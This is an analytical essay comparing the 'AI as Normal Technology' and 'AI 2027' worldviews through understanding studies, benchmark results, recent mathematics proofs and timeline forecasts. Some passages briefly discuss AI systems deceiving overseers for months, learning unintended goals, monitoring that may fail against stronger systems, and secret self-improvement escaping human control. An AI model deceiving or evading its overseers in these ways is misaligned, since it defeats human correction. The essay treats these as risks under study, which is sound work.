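Narayanan and Kapoor offered to hold moderated conversations rather than answer the reply point by point, which they thought would leave them talking past Alexander in turn. They had already held eight to ten such conversations with various partners over the previous year. The joint statement with members of the "AI 2027" team followed two months later.

Their guide corrects several misreadings. They did not use "normal" to mean predictable, and they cite the mental health crises of some chatbot users as an effect that surprised most observers. They also had not predicted that AI would stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some took this as support for the essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it. The essay is about what happens after AI improves, so slow progress in one product does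 not support it.

In their guide to "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that readers who look for a position between theirs and that of "AI 2027" risk inconsistency, because each worldview is a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and methods that support one another. They infer that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Yet they also separate their economic argument, that better AI cannot remove the obstacles to its use, from their safety argument, that people can control AI without aligning it, and say that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. Accepting only one is a middle ground, and they later acknowledged that many people hold it.

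Recursive self-improvement is the closest thing the two worldviews have to a shared test. Alexander's team expects it within two to ten years and calls it the key disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not a key disagreement for them, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology. But they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

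The footnote is hard to reconcile with their advice that no new breakthrough should make readers more skeptical of them. Suppose the thesis has a 60 percent chance of being wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement and a 10 percent chance otherwise. If the chance of self-improvement is 10 percent, the thesis has a 15 percent chance of being wrong. If a breakthrough raised the chance of self-improvement to 50 percent, the thesis would have a 35 percent chance of being wrong. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the change follows from the footnote, so their advice can hold only for breakthroughs that do not make self-improvement more likely.

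### Misuse does not wait for diffusion

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called the essay one of the wisest pieces on AI. He observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He accepted the essay's argument about jobs but not its argument about safety. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens argued that the essay was popular mainly because people wanted it to be true, and that AI may differ so much from normal technology that work on governance and alignment is urgent.

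A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new work, notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. The reviewer also expects readers to misinterpret the label "normal", though in a constructive way. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), which the same institute published, also criticizes people who write about AGI as if it would dissolve human institutions. It shares some of Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook but does not test their predictions.

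Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They say slow diffusion was never their reason for expecting society to cope with misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". In their view, the risk from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Automated tools for finding software flaws had surpassed human experts years before language models, and defenders used them to fix their systems. They concede that attackers had the advantage for a time when computer worms first appeared, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

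Kapoor and Narayanan define extraordinary intervention by three features: it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. It relaxed the restrictions after court rulings and changes in policy, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by only a few months. Restricting access would therefore gain little time, and they would want governments to use that time to build defenses.

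They also explain why governments have not built those defenses. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and local institutions to pass laws, find money and work together, which they think the American government does badly. This admission weakens their case for resilience more than they allow. The slow institutions that delay the use of AI in hospitals will also delay the hospitals' protection against it, but they will not delay attackers. A few months' warning would help a hospital more if it could act on it, and by their own account many cannot yet.

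## Whether AI systems understand what they process

Forecasts about AI depend heavily on how people read its test results. Narayanan and Kapoor object that tests tend to measure what AI does best. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes a more basic objection, that a system can answer a question correctly without having the concept the question is meant to test. If that happens often, high scores make machines look closer to general intelligence than they are.

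### Four fallacies about progress

AI researchers have swung between confidence and disappointment since the 1950s. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) blames such overconfidence partly on four fallacies.

One mistake Mitchell describes is treating success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress toward the moon. Another is assuming that whatever people find easy must be simple. People walk down a crowded sidewalk without noticing how much perception it takes, and are more impressed by a machine that plays chess, although chess has turned out to be easier for machines.

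The third fallacy concerns names. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the names. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone would still believe that it understood something. Mitchell extends the complaint to tests, because beating people on a "reading comprehension" test may require much less than comprehension.

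The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites evidence from psychology, linguistics and neuroscience that human thought depends on the body, emotions and social life, all of which most AI research ignores.

The warning about names holds however capable machines become. The other fallacies are partly predictions, and their record is uneven. Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, but within two years she described language models' conversation as astonishingly humanlike. She also gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, as an example of a supposed step toward general intelligence. Its successors now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so GPT-3 led much further than the comparison with a tree-climbing monkey suggests.

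### Two camps and several kinds of understanding

Large language models learn by predicting missing words in enormous collections of text. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) surveys how far researchers disagree about whether these models understand language. In a 2022 poll of 480 language researchers, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49 percent disagreed.

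Those who think language models understand what they process point to the models' fluency and test scores. Some also argue that a word gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that a model could learn this role from text. Their opponents answer that text teaches the form of language but not its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly, for example, without ever having been tickled. They also warn of the Eliza effect, the tendency to see understanding in a program because of what it writes. It is named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose inventor was surprised when people felt understood by it. These opponents argue that fluency impresses us because we have no intuition for what statistics can do at the scale of these models.

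Mitchell and Krakauer use an older model called BERT to illustrate the trouble with test scores. One test gave BERT an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose which of two statements fitted the argument, that stealing a car is a felony or that it is not. It did almost as well as people on such questions. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they altered the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than chance. Computer scientists call relying on such clues shortcut learning, and larger models may find shortcuts that no human tester would notice.

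According to Mitchell and Krakauer, human understanding rests on concepts, which are compact mental models of cause and effect. People form these from little data and use them to predict, explain and imagine alternatives. The survey leaves open the possibility that machines could understand. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether a system's methods should still be called shortcuts if statistical learning on a vast scale gave it the same abilities. They suggest that AI may already have produced new modes of understanding, suited to problems with plenty of recorded knowledge, while human understanding suits problems with little data and clear causes.

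*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that the survey offers no definition of understanding of its own. Without one, no experiment can establish whether machines "really" understand. Mitchell and her critics have argued mostly about whether an ability survives when the surface of a problem changes but the underlying idea stays the same, which experiments can establish.

### An exchange about analogies

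Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on analogy problems that used words, stories, strings of letters or digits arranged in a grid. A simple letter problem asks what i j k l becomes if a b c d becomes a b c e. The last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m.

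In a 2023 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3 with students on analogy problems. GPT-3's odds of solving a letter problem were about 1.8 times those of the 57 students. It also did better than students on digit grids, and the same kinds of problem tended to be difficult for both. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without specific training.

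Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar letter problems, and that a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine. They also offered another explanation for the difficulties GPT-3 shared with people, which was that people write down fewer solutions to problems they find hard, so a model's training data would contain fewer of them.

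To test the claim, they shuffled the alphabet. The new order began x y l k w b f z t n and ended p d i c s e.

In this alphabet, n comes right after t, and s comes right after c. If b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c becomes p d i s, because the rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. Someone who understands "the next one" only needs to look along the line of letters, but remembering ordinary alphabetical strings doesn't help.

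Hodel and West also made many of their problems harder by using letters two places apart. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems in four of the six categories. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where it could reuse letters from the problem. Webb had seen these examples and predicted that people would struggle too. Hodel and West then tested 121 students at the University of Washington, who did nearly as well on these as on the original problems.

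*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had already introduced the name "counterfactual tasks" for tasks changed in this way. They alter a familiar assumption but require the same reasoning, as in base-9 arithmetic. Martha Lewis and Mitchell used the same approach in a first study in early 2024, with shuffled alphabets and alphabets of invented symbols. The 136 people they tested did significantly better than three GPT models, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026).

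### Whether the models only failed to count

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied within months in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They accepted that models did badly on shuffled alphabets but disputed the reason. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet to solve these problems, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. On their account, failing these problems does not show that a model can't reason.

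They tested the explanation by giving the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually used code to count, though nobody told it to. It solved 40 of 60 problems with neighboring letters and 30 of 60 with letters two places apart, about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did much worse. With code, it also did about equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorized the published one. Almost half of its errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, as did 39 percent of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

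People in this experiment also did worse when the letters were two places apart, so Webb was partly right to predict that the altered problems would be harder for people. But the added difficulty was far too small to explain GPT-3's steep drop in performance.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, denied that the problems require counting. A solver can see that s follows c in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that c is its twenty-fourth letter. They had also asked the models directly for the next letter in each altered alphabet, and GPT-4 was right every time. An inability to find the next letter therefore can't explain all its failures on the simplest problems. Difficulty with counting could more plausibly explain failures on problems with a gap of two.

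Lewis and Mitchell then moved to tests that involve little counting. Webb and colleagues had defended the digit grids as their best evidence, arguing that they had invented the test and so it could not have been in any model's training data. In the original grids, the missing number was always in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another. In the story test, the task is to pick which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third. Here they changed the order of the answers and reworded the correct one.

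| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter problems, average over all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Digit grids, gap in the corner | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids, gap in a random place | 77% | 48% |
| Grids with symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, correct answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct answer listed second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories, correct answer reworded | 70% | 72% |

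The moved gap is the most damaging result for Webb and colleagues, because it leaves the rule unchanged and did not affect people's performance. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, so it had not misread the grid. A model trained to continue text may be better at finishing a pattern than at filling a gap within one, which would be another extra demand like counting. The symbol result supports Webb and colleagues, because using symbols hardly affected GPT-4's performance, as one would expect if it had learned the rules of the grids and not just facts about digits. On the stories, GPT-4 showed a bias toward the first answer, but there were only 18 stories, and it still matched people on the reworded versions.

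Each reply narrowed the dispute. Hodel and West made it necessary to distinguish solving familiar problems from solving unfamiliar ones. Webb and colleagues separated reasoning by analogy from the other skills a test requires, and conceded that people do not write code to count letters. Lewis and Mitchell showed that the weakness extended beyond letters, but they used simple prompts and did not test a model that could run code, so they did not refute Webb and colleagues' result with such a model. Lewis and Mitchell's experiments matter more for judging how a model reasons unaided, and Webb's matter more for judging what it can do with ordinary tools.

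The models involved are several generations old, so these results no longer show what current AI can do, but the disagreement about interpretation continues. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), which tests several models on a scrambled alphabet, still treats as open the question of whether success reflects reasoning about relations or learned statistical patterns.

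### Right answers from unintended rules

Reasoning (or "thinking") models scored much higher than earlier models on tests of abstraction. The best known of these tests is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 puzzles of the same kind, built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

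In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell's group asked models for each puzzle's rule as well as its answer. OpenAI's o3 got 77 percent of the answers right when it received the grids as numbers, compared with 73 percent for people who saw them as pictures. The group then judged by hand whether each rule used the concept the puzzle's designers intended.

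In one puzzle the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote exactly that. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each color, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples, but the color numbers were arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the new grid. About 27 percent of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7 percent for people.

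The human figure is uncertain. The group could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers, often because the rules were unclear or missing. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people used words like "shape" and "line" far more often than the models, which preferred "row" and "value". But the gap could still be well below 20 points. People given numbers instead of pictures might also have noticed patterns in the color numbers, but the group acknowledges that nobody has tested this.

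Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received pictures and could run code, it gave the right answer in 29 percent of cases but stated the intended rule in 40 percent. It had often found the rule but failed to draw the grid. Webb and colleagues had already argued, in discussing counting, that a failure may come from something other than the ability under test, and Mitchell's own group provided evidence for this here.

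The models have since improved, and the group has made the test harder. In *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell reasoned that someone who has learned a rule can use it in several ways. They asked five newer models to write each ARC rule as a program, recognize examples that break it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backward from a result to a possible starting grid. The three best models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84 to 89 percent of the ordinary puzzles. But the five models succeeded at all five tasks for only 21 to 58 percent of the rules, and for 1 to 8 percent on 50 new puzzles that the group made by hand.

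Part of that decline comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each one 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. This accounts for less of the result on the new puzzles, where even 8 percent implies a success rate of only about 60 percent on each use under the same assumption. Stronger evidence is that models often contradicted their own rule after stating it correctly. But only two or three members of the group checked that each new puzzle was solvable in the ordinary way, so there is no human score to compare with the 1 to 8 percent. Most of the models also had little time to reason.

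### Evidence from inside the models

Models' answers and stated rules are both outputs, but *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) also looked at what happens inside the models. The team, which included two members of Mitchell's group, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few, and gave them to models that anyone can download.

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the individual grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of puzzles and all ten in 23 percent. Its successes cluster, since randomly distributed errors would have let it solve all ten grids in only about 1 percent of puzzles. This is what one would expect if it had fully grasped some rules and missed others, rather than half-grasping many, though some puzzles are also easier.

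Mondorf and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity across puzzles. The activity was more similar for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, than for puzzles that called for different ones in 73 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent expected by chance. The figure barely changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. They take this as a sign that models form stable abstractions of operations. It is the best evidence so far against the view that models learn only surface patterns, but it is correlational, because nobody has yet altered the internal activity to see whether the answers change.

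Another result bears on the survey's claim that people need little data to form concepts. A small model trained only on these puzzles, with three examples of each, solved all ten grids in 2 percent of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it solved all ten in 58 percent, more than any of the large models did with three. Machines may still differ most from people in how many examples they need, rather than in whether they can form abstractions at all.

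### What would follow for risk

Webb, Holyoak and Lu are psychologists, and Hodel and West study information. Their dispute with Mitchell's group was about cognition. It tested her claims about what machines can do but did not address her conclusions about danger.

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined superintelligent machines that pursue a badly chosen goal, such as a climate system that cuts carbon dioxide by eliminating people. In her 2021 paper, Mitchell objects that these machines have vast intelligence but no common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests the two can be separated. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she presented the fallacies, it would be too hasty to dismiss such human traits as quirks, because any general intelligence might need them to some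 degree.

That is a reasonable doubt about the scenarios, but it is hard to reconcile with her survey. If machines can understand in a way unlike ours, then the fact that certain abilities occur together in humans is weak evidence that they must in machines. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures with superhuman skill without needing common sense.

If she is right that today's systems lack humanlike concepts, high scores would be weaker evidence that strong AGI is near, and forecasts that extrapolate from them would deserve less confidence. A system that fails on unfamiliar problems would also have trouble with a plan to take power, because the plan would involve very unfamiliar problems.

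AI systems that lack understanding could still be unsafe. Carlsmith's argument requires powerful agents, and a system can be powerful without understanding things as people do. People can also misuse a tool that understands nothing. Mitchell's group keeps finding systems that learn a rule that fits the examples but isn't the one their designers meant. This closely resembles the fault safety researchers fear, in which a system learns the wrong goal in training, as the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests did. Her evidence suggests both that AI is less capable and that alignment is harder.

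Unreliability is more reassuring for some tasks than for others. Someone searching for a flaw in a bank's software needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a one in ten chance, 22 independent attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. An AI system that had to deceive its overseers for months would have to avoid every mistake. Qwen passes 93 percent of the puzzles when one success is enough, but only 23 percent when every attempt must succeed.

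## Where the sides part on speed, and the record since 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop where participants looked for near-term questions that strongly divided them. To their surprise, they found none, even though the two groups have very different pictures of AI's future. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, who had co-written "AI 2027", and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who belonged to neither group.

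Carlini then brought Kapoor and Larsen together with Narayanan and two more members of the "AI 2027" team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. He drafted a joint statement from his conversations with them, and the other five rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it on its blog in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Each team kept its own view of the long run but agreed with the other about what would come before it. The statement does not offer a middle ground between those long-run views, which Narayanan and Kapoor had said in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, was hard to find.

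### Five predictions and six policies

Five of the statement's eleven points are predictions, and the two teams qualified most of them in different ways.

| Shared prediction | Narayanan and Kapoor's view | The "AI 2027" writers' view |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Strong AGI will need slow feedback from the world | AI may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
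| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Their framework would then have failed | It will more likely than not arrive in that time |
| AI may outscore the best humans on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | People will still do many jobs better for at least 50 years | Some benchmarks show how close AI research is to automation |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Such failures will probably last much longer than ten years | Developers will probably fix them within ten years |
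| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | It will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did | More important AI will follow very soon afterward |

The remaining six points concern policy. Both teams regard alignment as unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep today's AI from running critical systems such as data centers and nuclear weapons. They would require developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and they want governments to hire people who understand the technology. Both want useful AI to spread through the economy. They also agree that rapid self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic, so the public should learn quickly what the latest systems can do.

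On control, the "AI 2027" writers kept to the view in Alexander's reply, that safeguards such as monitoring will work only against weaker systems.

The two teams agree so much about the near future that it is harder to judge between their views. Whether a shared prediction succeeds or fails, the result counts equally for or against both.

### Whether a laboratory could build strong AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor describe strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They doubt that developers could produce it in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. They think a system would have to improve by working in the world and making mistakes, which would limit the pace of progress. "AI 2027" treats present systems as early signs of strong AGI and predicts continuous progress that becomes dramatically faster once AI fully automates AI research.

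Suppose a developer wants a system that can run a warehouse as well as the best human manager. If the system must learn from deliveries that go wrong, each round of learning takes weeks, however fast the developer's chips are. But a newly hired manager also has to learn that warehouse on the job. The teams' definition of strong AGI requires the ability to learn and adapt as well as top humans do, not knowledge of every job in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need the further claim that laboratories cannot create that ability, and the fact that local knowledge takes time to acquire is not enough to show this.

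A reader of the statement asked them whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. Alexander's team had raised the same doubt with its example of teenagers learning to drive.

### Mathematics and the forecast for 2029

Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". AI's progress in mathematics outpaced that forecast in less than a year.

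OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced the solution of a roughly 90-year-old problem about the equations of fluid motion. An unreleased model proved that smooth motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time. The company used 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that the agents had the solution about 88 hours after the first one started. Another model needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

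A month later OpenAI released a much larger set of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

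On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had stated it in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

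How far these results contradict the forecast depends on what "independently" means. The Riemann proof is the weakest case. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the months of expert guidance it took. The fluid problem is less clear. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on his sessions with its tools and got no answer, though the company told him that the model did not look up user data. The October papers are better evidence of independence because a single prompt leaves little room for guidance, although people still chose the problems.

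Neither team excluded mathematics from the forecast, and both were wrong about it. A defender of the forecast might also say that mathematics is not science in the relevant sense, since a proof needs no experiment. This defense fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory well, and rapid progress in mathematics does not refute them, because a system can improve at it without slow feedback from the world. Both teams had also expected that AI before strong AGI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods. If OpenAI's staff left the agents alone for most of those 88 hours, that expectation is out of date as well.

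The October release also suggests why mathematics advanced so quickly. If each group of papers corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it received. That success rate would be too low for a travel agent, but a mathematician can easily discard thousands of failed attempts, provided that a checker can identify them.

### Who misjudged the pace

The writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found company leaders a little too optimistic, as events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. The table gives some of his comparisons.

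| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
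| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion ("AI 2027") | About $65 billion |

The task lengths come from the evaluation organization METR, which measures them by how long a skilled person would need. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

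He gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated small gains. On the curve that progress followed, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark was as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to compare. Revenue is also an unreliable measure. In October, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But the errors on mathematics and programming are too large for either problem to explain away.

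Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy did much better. Most forecasters expected no large change in output or employment by now, and Todd finds none. People underestimated what AI could do but judged its economic effects about right, a pattern that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion would predict. This doesn't count against the "AI 2027" writers, however, because they had agreed that people would still be doing most jobs in early 2029.

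The results fit the joint prediction that most benchmarks might saturate by 2027 or 2028, and FrontierMath nearly did in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that high scores would not make the underlying work easy to automate, so testing their view requires evidence of how far that work has been automated.

### Where the work still slows down

Programming offers the best evidence, because AI has taken over more of it than of almost any other job. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies. A year earlier, people had hoped or feared that this would cause an explosion of new software and make programmers obsolete. Companies release software somewhat faster, he says, but they still need programmers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. An October study, reported by Ars Technica and summarized by AI Forecast Ledger, likewise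 found that programmers using AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough.

Narayanan expects the same in other office jobs. People can hand AI the tasks they understand well enough to specify, but they keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to notice when something has gone wrong. A company under pressure from competitors might remove it by reviewing less, which would speed up its work but weaken its control.

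Research also includes work that is hard to specify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a test in which leading AI agents tried to conduct open-ended research on AI. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The three see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Reviewers also reject many human papers, so the result would be more informative with a rejection rate for comparable human work. In his September note, Narayanan acknowledged that developers might soon overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgment.

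An unfinished study by P-Zero Research provides evidence for the other side. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the study found Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, meaning judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing. The study used tasks with checkable answers, so both findings could be correct. If they are, it matters how much of AI research has answers that a machine can check.

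Reliability still limits AI systems, even on well-defined tasks. A system that completes three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time will complete five in a row only about a third of the time, if its failures are independent and nobody corrects them. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by checking each step automatically. But for many of the mundane tasks in the joint statement, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website, there is no such check before the system spends the money.

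### How the "AI 2027" dates have moved

When "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025, its writers' median dates for strong AGI, meaning the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were already later than the title suggests. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November, Kokotajlo's had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which had been more conservative from the start, observed that several of the writers drifted toward its position during 2025 and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved back in early 2026.

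The later dates are for a different milestone, called the automated coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August 2026 the team brought its forecasts forward slightly again.

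The August forecast relies most on what the team calls coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In a simplified version of the method, the part of this factor above 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The uplift would then reach 20 about 21 months after August 2026, in spring 2028. The present uplift is hard to measure, though. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may well overestimate it, reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Starting from 4, with the 3.5-month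 doubling time the team derives from the employees' answers, moves it to spring 2027. Uncertainty about how much AI helps today can therefore shift the forecast by three years.

Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. The agreement made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three methods, and the team acknowledges that it may have subconsciously favored its existing views when making such guesses.

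The team also graded its own scenario and found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate, because China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as predicted. The team's largest error was predicting that public concern would rise, since the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The team has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which puts events further behind the scenario's schedule.

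Another revision brings the team closer to the skeptics. Its model now includes the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. Ord had criticized models of explosive growth for leaving out this kind of delay. The team's policy advice has changed more than its forecast dates. In July 2026, six people from the group proposed an international agreement aimed at delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*.

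### What would tell the two views apart

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their conclusions. In 2025 they conceded in a footnote that recursive self-improvement might prove them wrong. By July 2026 this exception had become part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by self-improvement. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organization, and the first question on its agenda is how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They still expect obstacles outside the technology to limit what self-improvement could do.

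Narayanan now also describes "full" self-improvement, a closed loop without people, as the point where human control could break. He considers it a better target for regulation than the computing power a developer uses. His September note discusses an Anthropic chart in which the share of tasks AI performed with complete autonomy was zero.

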